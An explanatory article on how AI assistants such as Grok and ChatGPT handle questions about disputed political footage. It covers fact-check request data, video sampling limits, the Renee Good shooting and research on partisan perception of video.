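# How an AI assistant should respond when asked what really happened in disputed political video

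## Who asks AI about disputed footage, and what the assistant can see

Contested footage is video whose authenticity, setting or meaning people dispute along political lines. Clips of police shootings, protests and air strikes often become contested within hours of appearing. Reporters, courts and official inquiries have traditionally worked out what such clips show, which can take from days to years. Since 2025 many people have also asked an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. The assistant may adjudicate, which means stating which competing account the evidence supports, or it may describe the clip and leave the dispute open, or decline to answer. How much it can responsibly say depends partly on what it receives, which is often less than the user sees.

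*Grok Your Facts?*, a May 2025 Deepfake Watch newsletter from the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, includes a typical request: "Does this video show anti-minority attacks in Bangladesh?" On X, a user who sees the clip in a post can reply, tag Grok and type "is this true?", and the bot answers publicly underneath. According to the German broadcaster DW, this habit grew after xAI opened Grok to non-paying users in December 2024.

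### How many people ask

The largest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which covers English-language fact-checking requests that X users made between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, a search-based assistant that also answers on X. The latest version, from September 2026, has 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*. The February 2026 version, which had a slightly higher total, put fact-checking requests, mostly about politics, economics and current events, at 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. In March 2026, Mantzarlis (2026) estimated in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of users send Grok such a request every day.

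People who ask Grok for a fact-check are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of people who ask Perplexity. Each assistant's users therefore lean toward one party before it answers any question about a clip. Members of both parties more often request checks on posts by Republicans.

These figures cover posts of every kind, most of them text. Requests rise around events that produce a lot of footage, but nobody has counted those about video separately. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) draws on about 130,000 posts showing how people used Grok in the first days of that conflict. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* covers 434 replies that tagged Grok under a post by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about the Los Angeles protests of June 2025. Nearly 68% of those replies fell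 into a group that included asking whether the post's pictures were authentic.

Research relies heavily on X because questions that people type privately into ChatGPT or Gemini leave no public record. Surveys give only a rough picture of this private use. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), but only a small proportion of voters knowingly use them for information about politics and elections. Someone who asks whether a viral clip is real may well not think of that as seeking political information.

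### Doubting what is true

Wack and Warren tested whether people ask about posts because the posts are false. They took a 10% random sample of replies on X from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 queries. After dropping deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts, and they recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of those queries. They then used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort the answers by verdict, type of dispute and the sources Grok gave.

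Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of those true. Of all the posts with an answer, it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and it declined to judge the remaining 2.1%. Some askers were only mocking the poster. Excluding the queries that looked insincere raises the share judged true from 51.4% to 53.2%.

Wack and Warren call believing something false *incorrect acceptance* and disbelieving something true *incorrect rejection*. A person who takes an old clip from another country for footage of last night's riot makes the first mistake, and a person who dismisses a genuine recording as AI-generated makes the second. Incorrect rejection is common. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than at recognising false news. If Grok's verdicts are roughly accurate, an assistant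 that treats every query as a sign that something is wrong with the footage would start from a bad assumption about half the time.

That condition matters because the 51.4% figure is based on Grok's verdicts, which can be wrong. Renault and colleagues had professionals rate 188 posts, and Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. Wack and Warren checked Grok's verdicts by giving a sample of the posts to Perplexity's search-based model, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But for posts with a picture or video, Perplexity's model received only the text and a note that media was attached. The check is therefore fairly reassuring about text claims but provides very little evidence about video.

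Only 5% of the answered queries, roughly 1,500, were about whether an image or video was authentic. Another 4.6% were about whether a quotation was correctly attributed, and 89.8% were about whether a claim was true. The 5% probably understates how often footage is involved. The search phrases leave out "is this real?" and "is this AI?", which people would naturally ask about a clip. The model that sorted the disputes also used only text, so it could easily have counted a post that claimed a massacre and attached a video of it as a dispute about a claim.

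Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers. It referred to unnamed reports or searches in 59.8% and offered no evidence in the other 9.8%, so most of its answers gave readers nothing to follow up.

### Fast answers that few people see

X has an older correction system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. The writer of a note marks the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". X displays the note under the post only if the writer chose "potentially misleading" and raters who usually disagree with one another find the note helpful. A note confirming that a doubted clip is genuine therefore cannot appear under the clip, however highly people rate it.

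In Wack and Warren's sample, volunteers had written 2,981 such confirming notes on 1,557 of the posts that users queried, and X displayed none of them. Even among posts that Grok judged false, only 7.0% carried a displayed note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true and 3.3% of the whole sample. Professional fact-checkers at 39 organisations also confirmed few claims, rating only 8% of those they checked as true. An AI assistant may therefore be the only source that tells someone who doubts an accurate claim that it is true.

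Grok also usually answers before a note appears. Its median reply time in early 2026 was 59 seconds. Among posts that eventually displayed a note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first query to Grok, and only 5.7% had one showing before anyone asked. X has since begun restricting Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, which is likely during a big breaking story.

Grok's replies are public, but few people usually see them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from March to May 2025, the first weeks after X let users summon the bot into a thread. The median reply got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Most users (76.8%) called on Grok only once. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of prompts, compared with 7.6% in Renault and colleagues' data, but the two teams sampled and classified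 prompts differently, so the gap is not evidence of a trend. People usually asked for verification about six hours after the post went up. A clip could already have spread by then, but this was still about fifteen hours before the typical helpful note appeared.

Most of Grok's replies reach few people, so it works more like a private adviser than a public corrector. A wrong reply about a clip can still mislead the person who asked, but it will usually mislead few others. The danger comes from the number of replies and from the few that go viral.

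It is not settled whether Grok is crowding out Community Notes volunteers. Indicator's *Grok is this true?*, from January 2026, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected the trend in Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's arrival. In the three months after it, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Bobek and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between how often users called Grok under a post and that post's chances of attracting note requests or a helpful note. These findings can both be right, because volunteers may drift away from the programme as a whole without reacting to what Grok does under any particular post.

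### What reaches the model

Someone who tags an assistant under a video has usually just watched it and tends to assume the assistant has too. But what the model receives depends on the software around it and varies a great deal.

In the most limited case, the model receives only the text of the post, the user's question and perhaps the rest of the thread. Its only information about the clip then comes from the caption, which is often what is in dispute. A link alone may be no better if the software cannot open it. Some products can, such as Google's Gemini, which accepts links to public YouTube videos and processes the footage.

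When the video does get through, it goes to a *vision-language model*, which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Such models normally receive only part of the clip. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, describes the steps for Gemini. By default, the software extracts one frame per second and converts each frame into tokens, the units of input that a language model processes. A frame takes up 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 otherwise. The software adds the soundtrack as a single compressed channel, at 32 tokens per second, and inserts a timestamp every second. The model then processes all of this in one pass along with the question.

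By default, Gemini samples one frame per second, so it receives only ten of the 300 frames a phone records in ten seconds at 30 frames a second. This hardly matters for a lecture, but Google warns that fast action may lose detail, and disputes over footage often depend on fast action. If a blow lasts 0.3 seconds and its timing is unrelated to the timing of the samples, the chance that any frame catches it is 30%. The order of events can be lost in the same way. If one man reaches for something half a second before another man fires, only a frame from that half second would show the order, and there is a 50% chance that the sample doesn't include one. The model can still write a fluent account of who moved first, because it has frames from before and after.

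Low resolution can also hide details such as a shop sign or a badge number. Google notes that higher settings help a model read fine text and pick out small details. Sound can make up for part of the loss, since a shot fired between two frames is still audible. But single-channel audio has no stereo cue to where the shot came from, and timestamps a second apart make it hard to match a bang to a movement. If a product passes on only still frames, the assistant can't hear a shouted order or a shot.

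Newer methods miss less of what happens between frames. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a feature Google launched on 1 September 2026. The model chooses which stretches of the video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to take pictures, sound or a transcript, instead of reading frames at a fixed rate. It can go back over two crucial seconds at a higher rate. Google reports up to 7% better quality, with the biggest cost savings on long recordings. The fixed rate, which developers can raise, remains their default, and Google still recommends it for clips under five minutes when speed matters, which covers most viral footage. App users generally don't know which setting applied. Doshi and Lučić promised the agentic feature to all Gemini app users "soon".

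Other companies' products handle video differently. According to xAI's *X Search*, developers who build on Grok can switch on a setting that lets it analyse videos in X posts, but not videos it finds through ordinary web search. That guide covers developers' own products, so it does not establish what the public bot does when it replies to a post. Anthropic's *Vision*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, describes how Claude processes images. A developer using that route would have to cut a clip into stills, and would lose the sound unless they also supplied a transcript. Vercel's *Video Input*, a guide from a company that connects developers to many models, warns that video support, sampling, length limits and the handling of sound all vary by model and provider. Two assistants can therefore give different answers about the same clip because they received different parts of it.

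Most assistants can also search for news reports, earlier fact-checks and other people's posts. When an old clip is reposted with a new caption, searching may help more than examining the footage, because somebody has often written about the clip before. There is much less to find in the first hours after an event. Al Jazeera points out that Grok sometimes relies on public posts by X users, which are not always accurate. During a political fight, many of those posts come from people arguing for one side.

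A higher frame rate would not show what the camera never recorded, such as the minute before filming began, the person behind the phone, or the street around the corner. The user cannot see these things in the video either. An assistant that makes a claim about them is relying on somebody else's account, whether or not it names the source.

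## The separate questions inside “what really happened?”

In a dispute over footage, "what really happened?" usually contains five questions: whether the file is authentic, where and when it was recorded, what can be seen and heard in it, what viewers have to infer from it, and who is to blame. Each needs its own kind of evidence, so an assistant may be able to answer one with near certainty but have almost no evidence for another.

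A video is authentic if a camera recorded the events it shows and nobody has since generated, removed or changed anything that matters to the dispute. The best evidence is the original file from the person who filmed it, along with independent recordings of the same moment. Close viewing can sometimes expose a fake, for instance when a person's hand merges with a door, but it can't prove that a video is authentic, because a fake may have no visible flaws.

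The question of setting is whether the clip shows the claimed place, date and people. Miscaptioned footage is authentic but shows a different event, place or date. Checking the setting requires comparing the clip with maps, weather records, earlier uploads or known photographs of the people in it. The video alone is never enough, because even a legible street sign helps only a viewer who can find out where that street is.

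Questions of content are about what anyone can see and hear in the recording, such as who moved where, in what order, and which words are audible. The video is the main evidence for these questions and sometimes the only evidence needed. A bad angle or a blurred picture can still leave some of them unanswered, and footage from another camera may answer them.

Inference covers facts that the clip does not record directly, such as what a person intended, could see or believed, and what happened before the clip began. Questions about these facts have true answers, but most of the evidence is outside the clip, in longer recordings, witness statements, messages and measurements of the scene. For example, investigators can often work out whether an officer standing at a certain spot had a clear view of a car's front wheels. A video can make it likely that he did or did not notice the wheels, but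 it cannot settle the question, because noticing is a fact about his mind.

The question of blame is who was at fault, legally or morally. A recording alone can't answer it, because legal fault depends on a rule and someone with the authority to apply it, and moral fault depends on values, which people may disagree about even when they agree on every fact.

The answers also depend on one another. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge police force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, so legal blame depends partly on what such an officer would have perceived. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court held that courts must also consider the events leading up to the moment of danger, so a ten-second clip that begins at that moment leaves out evidence a court would have to weigh.

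### The shooting of Renee Good

On the morning of 7 January 2026, Jonathan Ross shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen, as she sat at the wheel of her car in Minneapolis. Ross is an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE was carrying out a large crackdown in the city at the time. Several people filmed the encounter, including Good's partner and Ross.

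Hardly anyone disputes the authenticity or setting of the main videos. Fabricated images also circulated, including AI-made pictures presented as showing the masked agent's face, but both sides base their arguments on the same genuine footage. When Ross's phone video came out on 9 January, a spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, invited Americans to watch it and judge for themselves.

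The federal account is that Good attacked the agents with her car. According to Newsweek's *Race against clock to serve ice agent in Renée good killing* (2026), DHS has said she "weaponized her vehicle" and Ross fired in self-defence. Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, said Good had tried to run agents over and ram them. President Trump went further, saying she "violently, willfully, and viciously ran over" the officer. Officials later reported that Ross had suffered internal bleeding, but gave no details.

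Together, the videos support a different sequence. Good's SUV stood sideways across a one-way street. Two agents got out of a pickup truck and approached the SUV, and one of them swore at Good and repeatedly ordered her to get out. An agent reached through her open window. She reversed a few feet while Ross walked to the front left of the car. She then drove forward, steering right, away from Ross and in the direction of traffic. Ross, who stayed on his feet throughout, fired three times in under a second. The New York Times concluded from the footage that the first shot went through the windscreen and the other two through the driver's side window as the car passed him.

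Journalists disagree about whether the SUV touched Ross. A grainy video from down the street appears to show that it did, while one from behind the SUV shows Ross moving clear of its path. The Washington Post, the BBC and the investigative group Bellingcat judged that the footage did not clearly show whether the SUV struck him. The Times of London thought a front corner had clipped him. Ross's own phone video does not settle the question, because the camera jerked toward the sky at the crucial moment.

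The footage therefore contradicts Trump's statement that Good ran Ross over, but it leaves open the weaker claim that her car hit him. An assistant that treated both claims as equally doubtful would misstate the evidence. An assistant would also struggle to check the order of the shots if it received only one frame per second.

Good's intent has to be inferred. The direction of her wheels suggests that she was trying to leave, as does her earlier behaviour. She had waved other vehicles past and told Ross she wasn't mad at him. But she also drove forward after an order to get out, with an agent close to the front of her car. The evidence favours an intent to drive away, though it cannot rule out that she was willing to risk hitting someone.

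Self-defence depends on what Ross believed, which is a separate question from what Good intended. He could have feared for his life even if she had no wish to hurt him. In June 2025 another driver had dragged him about 50 yards with a car, and federal officials brought this up after the shooting. It might help explain why he was afraid, but it does not establish that his fear was reasonable or that shooting was justified. Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, skipped these questions and added a motive to the movement shown in the videos when he said that everybody could watch them and see a car "trying to take his life".

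### Where the investigations stand

Eleven months after the shooting, nobody with the authority to decide legal blame has done so. Federal and state investigators at first agreed to work together. Federal officials then removed Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, which normally investigates police shootings in the state, from the investigation, according to the Star Tribune's *Does Mary Moriarty have a path to prosecute ICE agent?*. KAXE (2026) reported that Blanche, who has since become acting attorney general, said there would be no federal civil rights investigation into the killing.

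The Hennepin County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes serious crime in Minneapolis, went ahead without federal help. It formally demanded the federal evidence by 17 February, and in March it joined the state in suing for it. WGAU's *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in investigation into protest shooting deaths* (2026) reports that prosecutors announced on 13 July that they had obtained the evidence, including body-camera footage and statements by agents. So for six months the public argued over the videos while state investigators lacked some of the most useful evidence about what the videos did not show.

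*ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026) reports that the state investigation was still open on 20 August. The county attorney, Mary Moriarty, did not seek re-election, and in *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms*, Sledge (2026) expected her successor to decide on charges. *Frazier narrowly defeats Folk in race for Hennepin County attorney* (MPR News, 2026) reports that Cedrick Frazier won the November election by less than two percentage points. His yard signs read "PROSECUTE ICE", but he told Sledge that he had made no decision about any case involving federal agents. The Hennepin County Attorney's Office announcements from 7 October to 16 November include no charge against Ross.

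The lack of a charge against Ross does not mean he was found to have acted lawfully. The Star Tribune describes a high legal threshold for charging him, and a state prosecution could end up in federal court. Federal officers have some protection from state prosecution for acts that were a "necessary and proper" part of their duties. The Associated Press' *Minnesota county charges an ICE officer in a nonfatal shooting* (2026) reports that in May the county still charged another ICE officer, Christian Castro, with assault and falsely reporting a crime after a nonfatal shooting during the same crackdown. Castro's case cannot show whether Ross is guilty, but the false-reporting charge illustrates why an officer's account of a shooting needs checking like anyone else's.

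Good's relatives also filed two civil lawsuits on 1 October, according to ABC News' *Family of Renee Good sues US government over fatal ICE shooting* (2026). Reason's *2 lawsuits cast further doubt on the claim* (2026) reports that the complaints allege Ross was in no danger when he fired. One suit names Ross and six other current or former officials, and the family has until 30 December to serve him with the papers. On 4 December, Newsweek could not establish whether they had done so. The complaints present one side's case, which no court has yet tested.

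### ChatGPT's answer and Katie Miller's objection

On 8 January, the day after the shooting, an X user shared screenshots of a ChatGPT answer about it. Katie Miller, a conservative commentator and former Trump aide, replied that ChatGPT was "dangerously woke". The Daily Beast's *MAGA Goon Rages at ‘Woke’ ChatGPT Take on Mom’s Slaying by ICE*, which is hostile to Miller, quotes two sentences from the screenshots. According to the first, ICE agents "gave conflicting commands", "escalated a chaotic stop" and "fired" when Good "tried to leave". According to the second, the agent "who pulled the trigger" is responsible for the shooting.

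Neither sentence raises authenticity or setting, which was reasonable for footage that both sides accepted. The rest of the wording mixes content, inference and blame:

| Words in the answer | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "fired" | Content | Several cameras recorded the shooting. Only Ross fired, so the plural "agents" is wrong. |
| "gave conflicting commands" | Content | The order to get out is audible. A witness reported that another agent told Good to drive away. |
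| "tried to leave" | Inference | The steering and the direction of travel support it. |
| "escalated a chaotic stop" | Inference and blame | It depends on who made the encounter more dangerous, and on what the agents should have done. |
| "responsibility" | Content or blame | It depends on which meaning the reader takes. |

"Escalated" is a characterisation. The recordings contain the shouted orders, the hand through the window and Ross's walk to the front of the car. Someone who calls this escalation must also believe that the agents made a calmer situation more dangerous, and usually implies that they should have acted otherwise. A defender of the agents would say that Good escalated by driving off. The family's lawyers blame Ross for stepping in front of the car. The footage can inform this argument, but saying that the agents "escalated" takes a side in it.

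"Responsibility" is harder, because it has at least three meanings. If it means cause, the sentence is true, and almost nobody disputes that Ross fired the shots that killed Good. If it means legal liability, the sentence was premature in January and still is in December. If it means moral blame, ChatGPT was giving an opinion. The phrase "who pulled the trigger" suggests cause, but after a sentence that faults the agents for escalating, most readers would probably take it as a verdict. ChatGPT could have avoided the problem by saying that Ross shot Good and that no investigation had yet decided whether he was justified.

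The answer also opened with "based on available video and reporting". A screenshot can't show whether the model processed any footage or only read news articles about it. The available evidence was limited because Ross's phone video had not yet been released.

Miller's objection also mixes the questions. According to The Daily Beast, she claimed that ChatGPT had mischaracterised the sequence of events, and she warned against "an AI that wrongly judges an outcome". If she meant the sequence, the footage mostly supports ChatGPT, since Ross did fire as the car was moving off. If she meant the judgement of blame, she had a point, because there was no basis for a legal verdict after one day. The same objection would apply to federal officials, who had by then declared the shooting self-defence. Miller's husband, the senior White House official Stephen Miller, is now a defendant in the family's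 lawsuit, which gives her a stake in the dispute but doesn't affect whether her objection was correct.

The New Republic also covered the complaint. The user's prompt and the rest of the conversation are not known. Asking "who is responsible, in one sentence?" would have pushed the model toward a verdict more than asking "what does the video show?" The model may also have added caveats that the screenshots left out. Two sentences without their context cannot show how ChatGPT usually answered questions about the shooting, so they are weak evidence for Miller's charge of political bias.

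### Verbs that carry a conclusion

Ordinary verbs of movement are harder to recognize as interpretation than words such as "responsibility", because they look like pure description. "Fled" means that someone moved away to escape, and it often hints at guilt. "Lunged" implies that the movement was sudden and usually that it was aggressive. "Rammed" implies forceful contact and, when the subject is a driver, normally intent.

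A simple way to find the hidden part is to keep every movement in the recording the same, imagine that the person had a different state of mind, and check whether the sentence is still true. If Good panicked, never noticed Ross and brushed against him by accident, "the car moved forward" and "the car touched him" would still be true, but "she tried to ram him" would be false. The last sentence therefore contains an inference about intent and needs evidence for it.

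Sympathetic wording can fail the test too. "She tried to drive away" attributes a purpose to Good, though one with better evidence. A neutral description would be that she steered right and drove forward. An assistant can then add, in a separate sentence, that her steering suggests she was trying to leave, so the user gets the same conclusion and can see the evidence for it.

Legal labels need a similar test, in which we imagine the same movements under a different law or with a different motive. A week after the shooting, Techdirt's *Prosecutors Flee DOJ After Being Told To Investigate The Murdered Woman* (2026) stated that Ross had "murdered" Good. "Killed" describes the video's content, but "murdered" also means that the killing was a crime, which no court had found. DHS called Good's driving "domestic terrorism", which under federal law involves an apparent aim of intimidating the public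 or influencing the government. No video shows her pursuing such an aim. Both labels went beyond the evidence, and DHS's also relied on a description of the driving that the footage largely contradicts.

Bland wording can also mislead. "A woman died after an encounter with ICE" contains no loaded verb, but it leaves out the best-established fact in the case, that an agent shot her. An assistant that removes every strong word to seem fair may hide what the cameras recorded.

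Asking for a story makes loaded wording more likely, because a story needs motives to link its events. A use-of-force report, for example, has to explain why the officer thought force was necessary, which pictures of the scene do not show. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic of immigration agents' use of ChatGPT for such reports, who warned that asking for the narrative amounts to "begging it to make up facts".

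### Whether fact and interpretation can be separated

A sceptic could object that the scheme depends on a line between fact and interpretation that does not exist. Philosophers of science have long argued that observation depends on what the observer already believes. Even "she steered right" treats the turning of a wheel as something a person did on purpose. Many everyday words, such as "cruel" or "reckless", describe and evaluate at once and cannot be neatly split into factual and moral parts. Choosing where to begin is also an interpretation. An account that starts with Good's car blocking the street reads differently from one that starts with an agent reaching through her window, even if every sentence in both is true. In experiments, viewers with different values report different facts from the same video.

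Much of this is correct, but the scheme doesn't need a sharp line. It only needs some statements to require more evidence from outside the recording than others. "Ross fired three shots" requires very little, "Good meant to hit him" requires much more, and "Ross committed murder" requires a legal rule as well. People can rank these statements even if they disagree about where description stops and interpretation starts.

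The ranking is useful because opponents often agree on the questions at its lower end. Good's family and DHS agree that Ross shot her while she was at the wheel, but they disagree about what she intended, whether he was in danger and whether the shooting was lawful. An assistant can show users where the disagreement begins by answering these questions separately instead of giving a single verdict.

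The reply does not remove the problem of selection. Someone still has to decide which true sentences to include and where to begin, and checking individual words will not catch a misleading choice. An assistant can reduce the harm by stating when the footage starts and including the facts each side relies on most.

The ranking also doesn't measure certainty. Careful analysts still disagree about whether the car touched Ross, even though that is purely a question of content. Nobody seriously doubts the inference that he meant to pull the trigger. An assistant therefore has to judge its confidence in each claim separately, without assuming that everything visible is certain or that every inference is a guess.

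## Why people who watch the same video disagree

Viewers' loyalties and how the footage is shot and played back both affect what people say a political video shows, though people arguing over one often insist that anyone can see what happened. Since the 1950s, psychologists have shown the same recording to people on opposite sides and compared what they report. They have also varied the recording, by slowing it down or changing the camera. Loyalties divide viewers most over questions of blame.

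### A rough football game

On 23 November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth at American football. Princeton's star, Dick Kazmaier, went off with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. Each college's student newspaper blamed the other side. Hastorf and Cantril used the quarrel to study perception in *They Saw a Game* (1954). A week after the game, they questioned 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students. Among the Princeton students, 86% said Dartmouth had started the rough play. Only 36% of the Dartmouth students agreed, while 53% thought both teams had started it.

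The researchers then showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students, who marked each breach of the rules as they watched. Princeton students marked an average of 9.8 breaches by Dartmouth's team, while Dartmouth students marked 4.3. The counts for Princeton's team were nearly equal, at 4.2 from Princeton students and 4.4 from Dartmouth students. One Dartmouth alumnus, who had heard about his team's fouls but couldn't find them in the film, sent a telegram asking for the part he thought was missing.

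Hastorf and Cantril's data don't support their conclusion that there is no such "thing" as a game "existing 'out there'" for people to observe. To mark a foul, a student had to notice a movement and judge it illegal, so the Princeton students may have seen the same tackles and applied the rules more strictly. The students had also had weeks to read partisan coverage. Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, note that people widely cite the study as evidence of unwitting distortion. But a count of fouls can't show whether students saw the game differently or judged it more harshly.

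The researchers also had no expert count to compare with the students' answers. The referees penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which fits the Princeton students' view that Dartmouth fouled more. But yardage is a crude measure of how often a team fouled, because some fouls carry bigger penalties than others.

### The car chase in Scott v. Harris

Half a century later, the US Supreme Court gave researchers a better test. In March 2001, police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for driving 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He fled, and after about six minutes and nine miles, officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralysed. He sued, arguing that Scott had used unreasonable force.

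Scott asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when a jury would have no real factual dispute to decide. A court considering such a request normally has to accept the other side's version of disputed facts. The appeals court did so, and described Harris as staying in control, slowing for turns and mostly using his indicators on nearly empty roads. In 2007 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the police video contradicted Harris's version so plainly that no reasonable jury could believe it. He said the video showed Harris swerving around more than a dozen cars, crossing the double yellow line and running several red lights. The Court put the video on its website and said it was happy to let the footage "speak for itself".

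Justice John Paul Stevens watched the same video and thought it confirmed the lower courts' view. A driver can run red lights and still use his indicators, so the two descriptions are more compatible than either side acknowledged, and much of the dispute was about which true details mattered.

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the chase to about 1,350 American adults from an online panel. The viewers read a list of facts both parties accepted, then watched six minutes of footage as if they were jurors. About 75% agreed that the danger justified Scott's decision to risk Harris's life to end the chase, and 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police. But 45% thought the chase had not been worth the danger to the public.

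Viewers' answers varied with their race, politics and values. To show the combined effect, the researchers used a statistical model to predict how particular kinds of people would answer. One was a rich, white, very conservative man from Arizona who favoured hierarchy and self-reliance. Another was a Black liberal woman from Pennsylvania with a modest income, who favoured equality and collective responsibility. The table shows the predicted levels of agreement added together.

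| Statement | Conservative man | Average American | Liberal woman | Gap between the man and the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93% | 88% | 67% | 26 points |
| Harris put the police at serious risk of death | 86% | 81% | 60% | 26 points |
| The danger justified ramming him | 87% | 78% | 36% | 51 points |
| The chase was worth the danger | 76% | 55% | 23% | 53 points |
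| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 29% | 65 points |

The gap is smallest for the danger of the driving, which the video shows fairly directly, and largest for fault. The model predicts that even among people like the liberal woman, two-thirds would see a deadly risk to the public. These two profiles are near the extremes. All the personal characteristics in the researchers' models together accounted for only 4% to 14% of the variation in answers, so the researchers could not have predicted a viewer's answers well from that person's politics.

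Stevens explained the split among the justices differently, suggesting that his younger colleagues found the driving frightening because they had not learned to drive on two-lane roads. The survey did not support this, since older viewers saw just as much danger to the public and the police as younger viewers did.

Kahan and colleagues thought the ruling against Harris might be defensible, but they objected to the Court calling everyone who saw the facts differently unreasonable.

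### One demonstration, two causes

A survey like this can't rule out that liberals and conservatives differ in some other way that affects how they watch car chases. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *They Saw a Protest* (2012), addressed that problem by showing all viewers the same footage and varying what they believed the protest was about. Half believed the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed they were outside a military recruitment centre, opposing the ban on openly gay and lesbian service members. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, viewers acted as jurors in a lawsuit over whether the police had been right to break up the demonstration.

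The researchers sorted viewers by two pairs of values, hierarchical or egalitarian and individualist or communitarian. A passage from the paper, which a reader posted on Hacker News, gives the share of each group who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians:

| Viewers' values | Abortion clinic | Recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 62% | 83% |
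| Egalitarian and communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian and individualist | 76% | 45% |

Both hierarchical groups were more likely to see blocking at the recruitment centre, and both egalitarian groups were more likely to see it at the clinic. The simple average of the four groups hardly changed, from 58% to 59%, so changing the cause mainly altered which viewers saw blocking, a much more concrete matter than fault. Answers about whether protesters had screamed in people's faces followed a similar pattern.

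Kahan and his co-authors attribute the pattern to *motivated cognition*, in which people unconsciously reach the factual beliefs that suit their group. Expectations could also explain some of it. A viewer who has only known peaceful anti-abortion protests may give the demonstrators the benefit of the doubt when the picture is unclear, without any wish to protect a group. Under either explanation, something outside the video changed what people reported seeing in it. A false caption could have the same effect.

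### Watching closely

Watching more closely doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. *Justice is not blind* (Granot, Balcetis and colleagues, 2014) examines how visual attention and group loyalty together affect decisions about punishment. The Yale Daily News' *Video evidence not immune from bias* (2014) reports that the groups punished differently only when viewers stared intently at the person they were judging. In the last of the three experiments, the researchers gave people fake personality tests as a pretext for assigning them to sides at random, then showed them a staged fight between actors. Viewers who identified strongly with their side recalled the other side's actor less accurately. Because the sides were random, life experience could not have caused the difference between them. Telling two partisans to watch the clip again more carefully may therefore increase their disagreement.

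### Slow motion

How a clip is presented can also affect viewers who have no stake in it. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcasts of violent tackles in professional American football. People who watched in slow motion were more likely to think the act was intentional, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act. Knowing the true duration did not remove the effect, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, summarised in MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016), showing both speeds reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. This finding bears on a homicide case described in WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion,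 Study Finds*, in which prosecutors argued that slow motion could not have biased the jurors because they had seen both versions.

Later research on football referees has had mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that slow motion raised the odds of a harsher penalty, especially for high-impact tackles. But Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found no consistent bias. They showed 60 incidents from European leagues to 80 elite English officials at normal or quarter speed. The officials called 53.8% of the contacts deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Slow motion instead made the officials harsher on the worst fouls and more lenient on moderate ones, so they distinguished more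 clearly between the two.

This study did not exactly repeat the 2016 experiments. Mather and Breivik note that the original sports experiment used a single tackle and online volunteers with no refereeing expertise. Their own clips all lasted six seconds, so the slow versions left out most of the build-up, which could have hidden an effect of slow motion. The safest reading is that slow motion can make acts look more deliberate to ordinary viewers, and that trained officials judging familiar kinds of incident may resist this effect.

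When a clip has been slowed down, an assistant can at least say how long the action really took by multiplying the clip's length by its playback speed. Ten seconds of footage at quarter speed shows 2.5 seconds of action. The three shots that killed Renee Good took less than a second, but at quarter speed they would last almost four.

### Body cameras and dashboard cameras

A body camera shows little of the officer wearing it, whereas a dashboard camera often shows the officer's whole body. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in eight experiments. In the first, 250 people watched real police incidents and rated from 1 to 7 how intentionally the officer had acted. The average was 5.10 for body-camera footage and 5.61 for dashboard footage. The effect across all eight experiments was moderate,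 with a correlation of 0.30.

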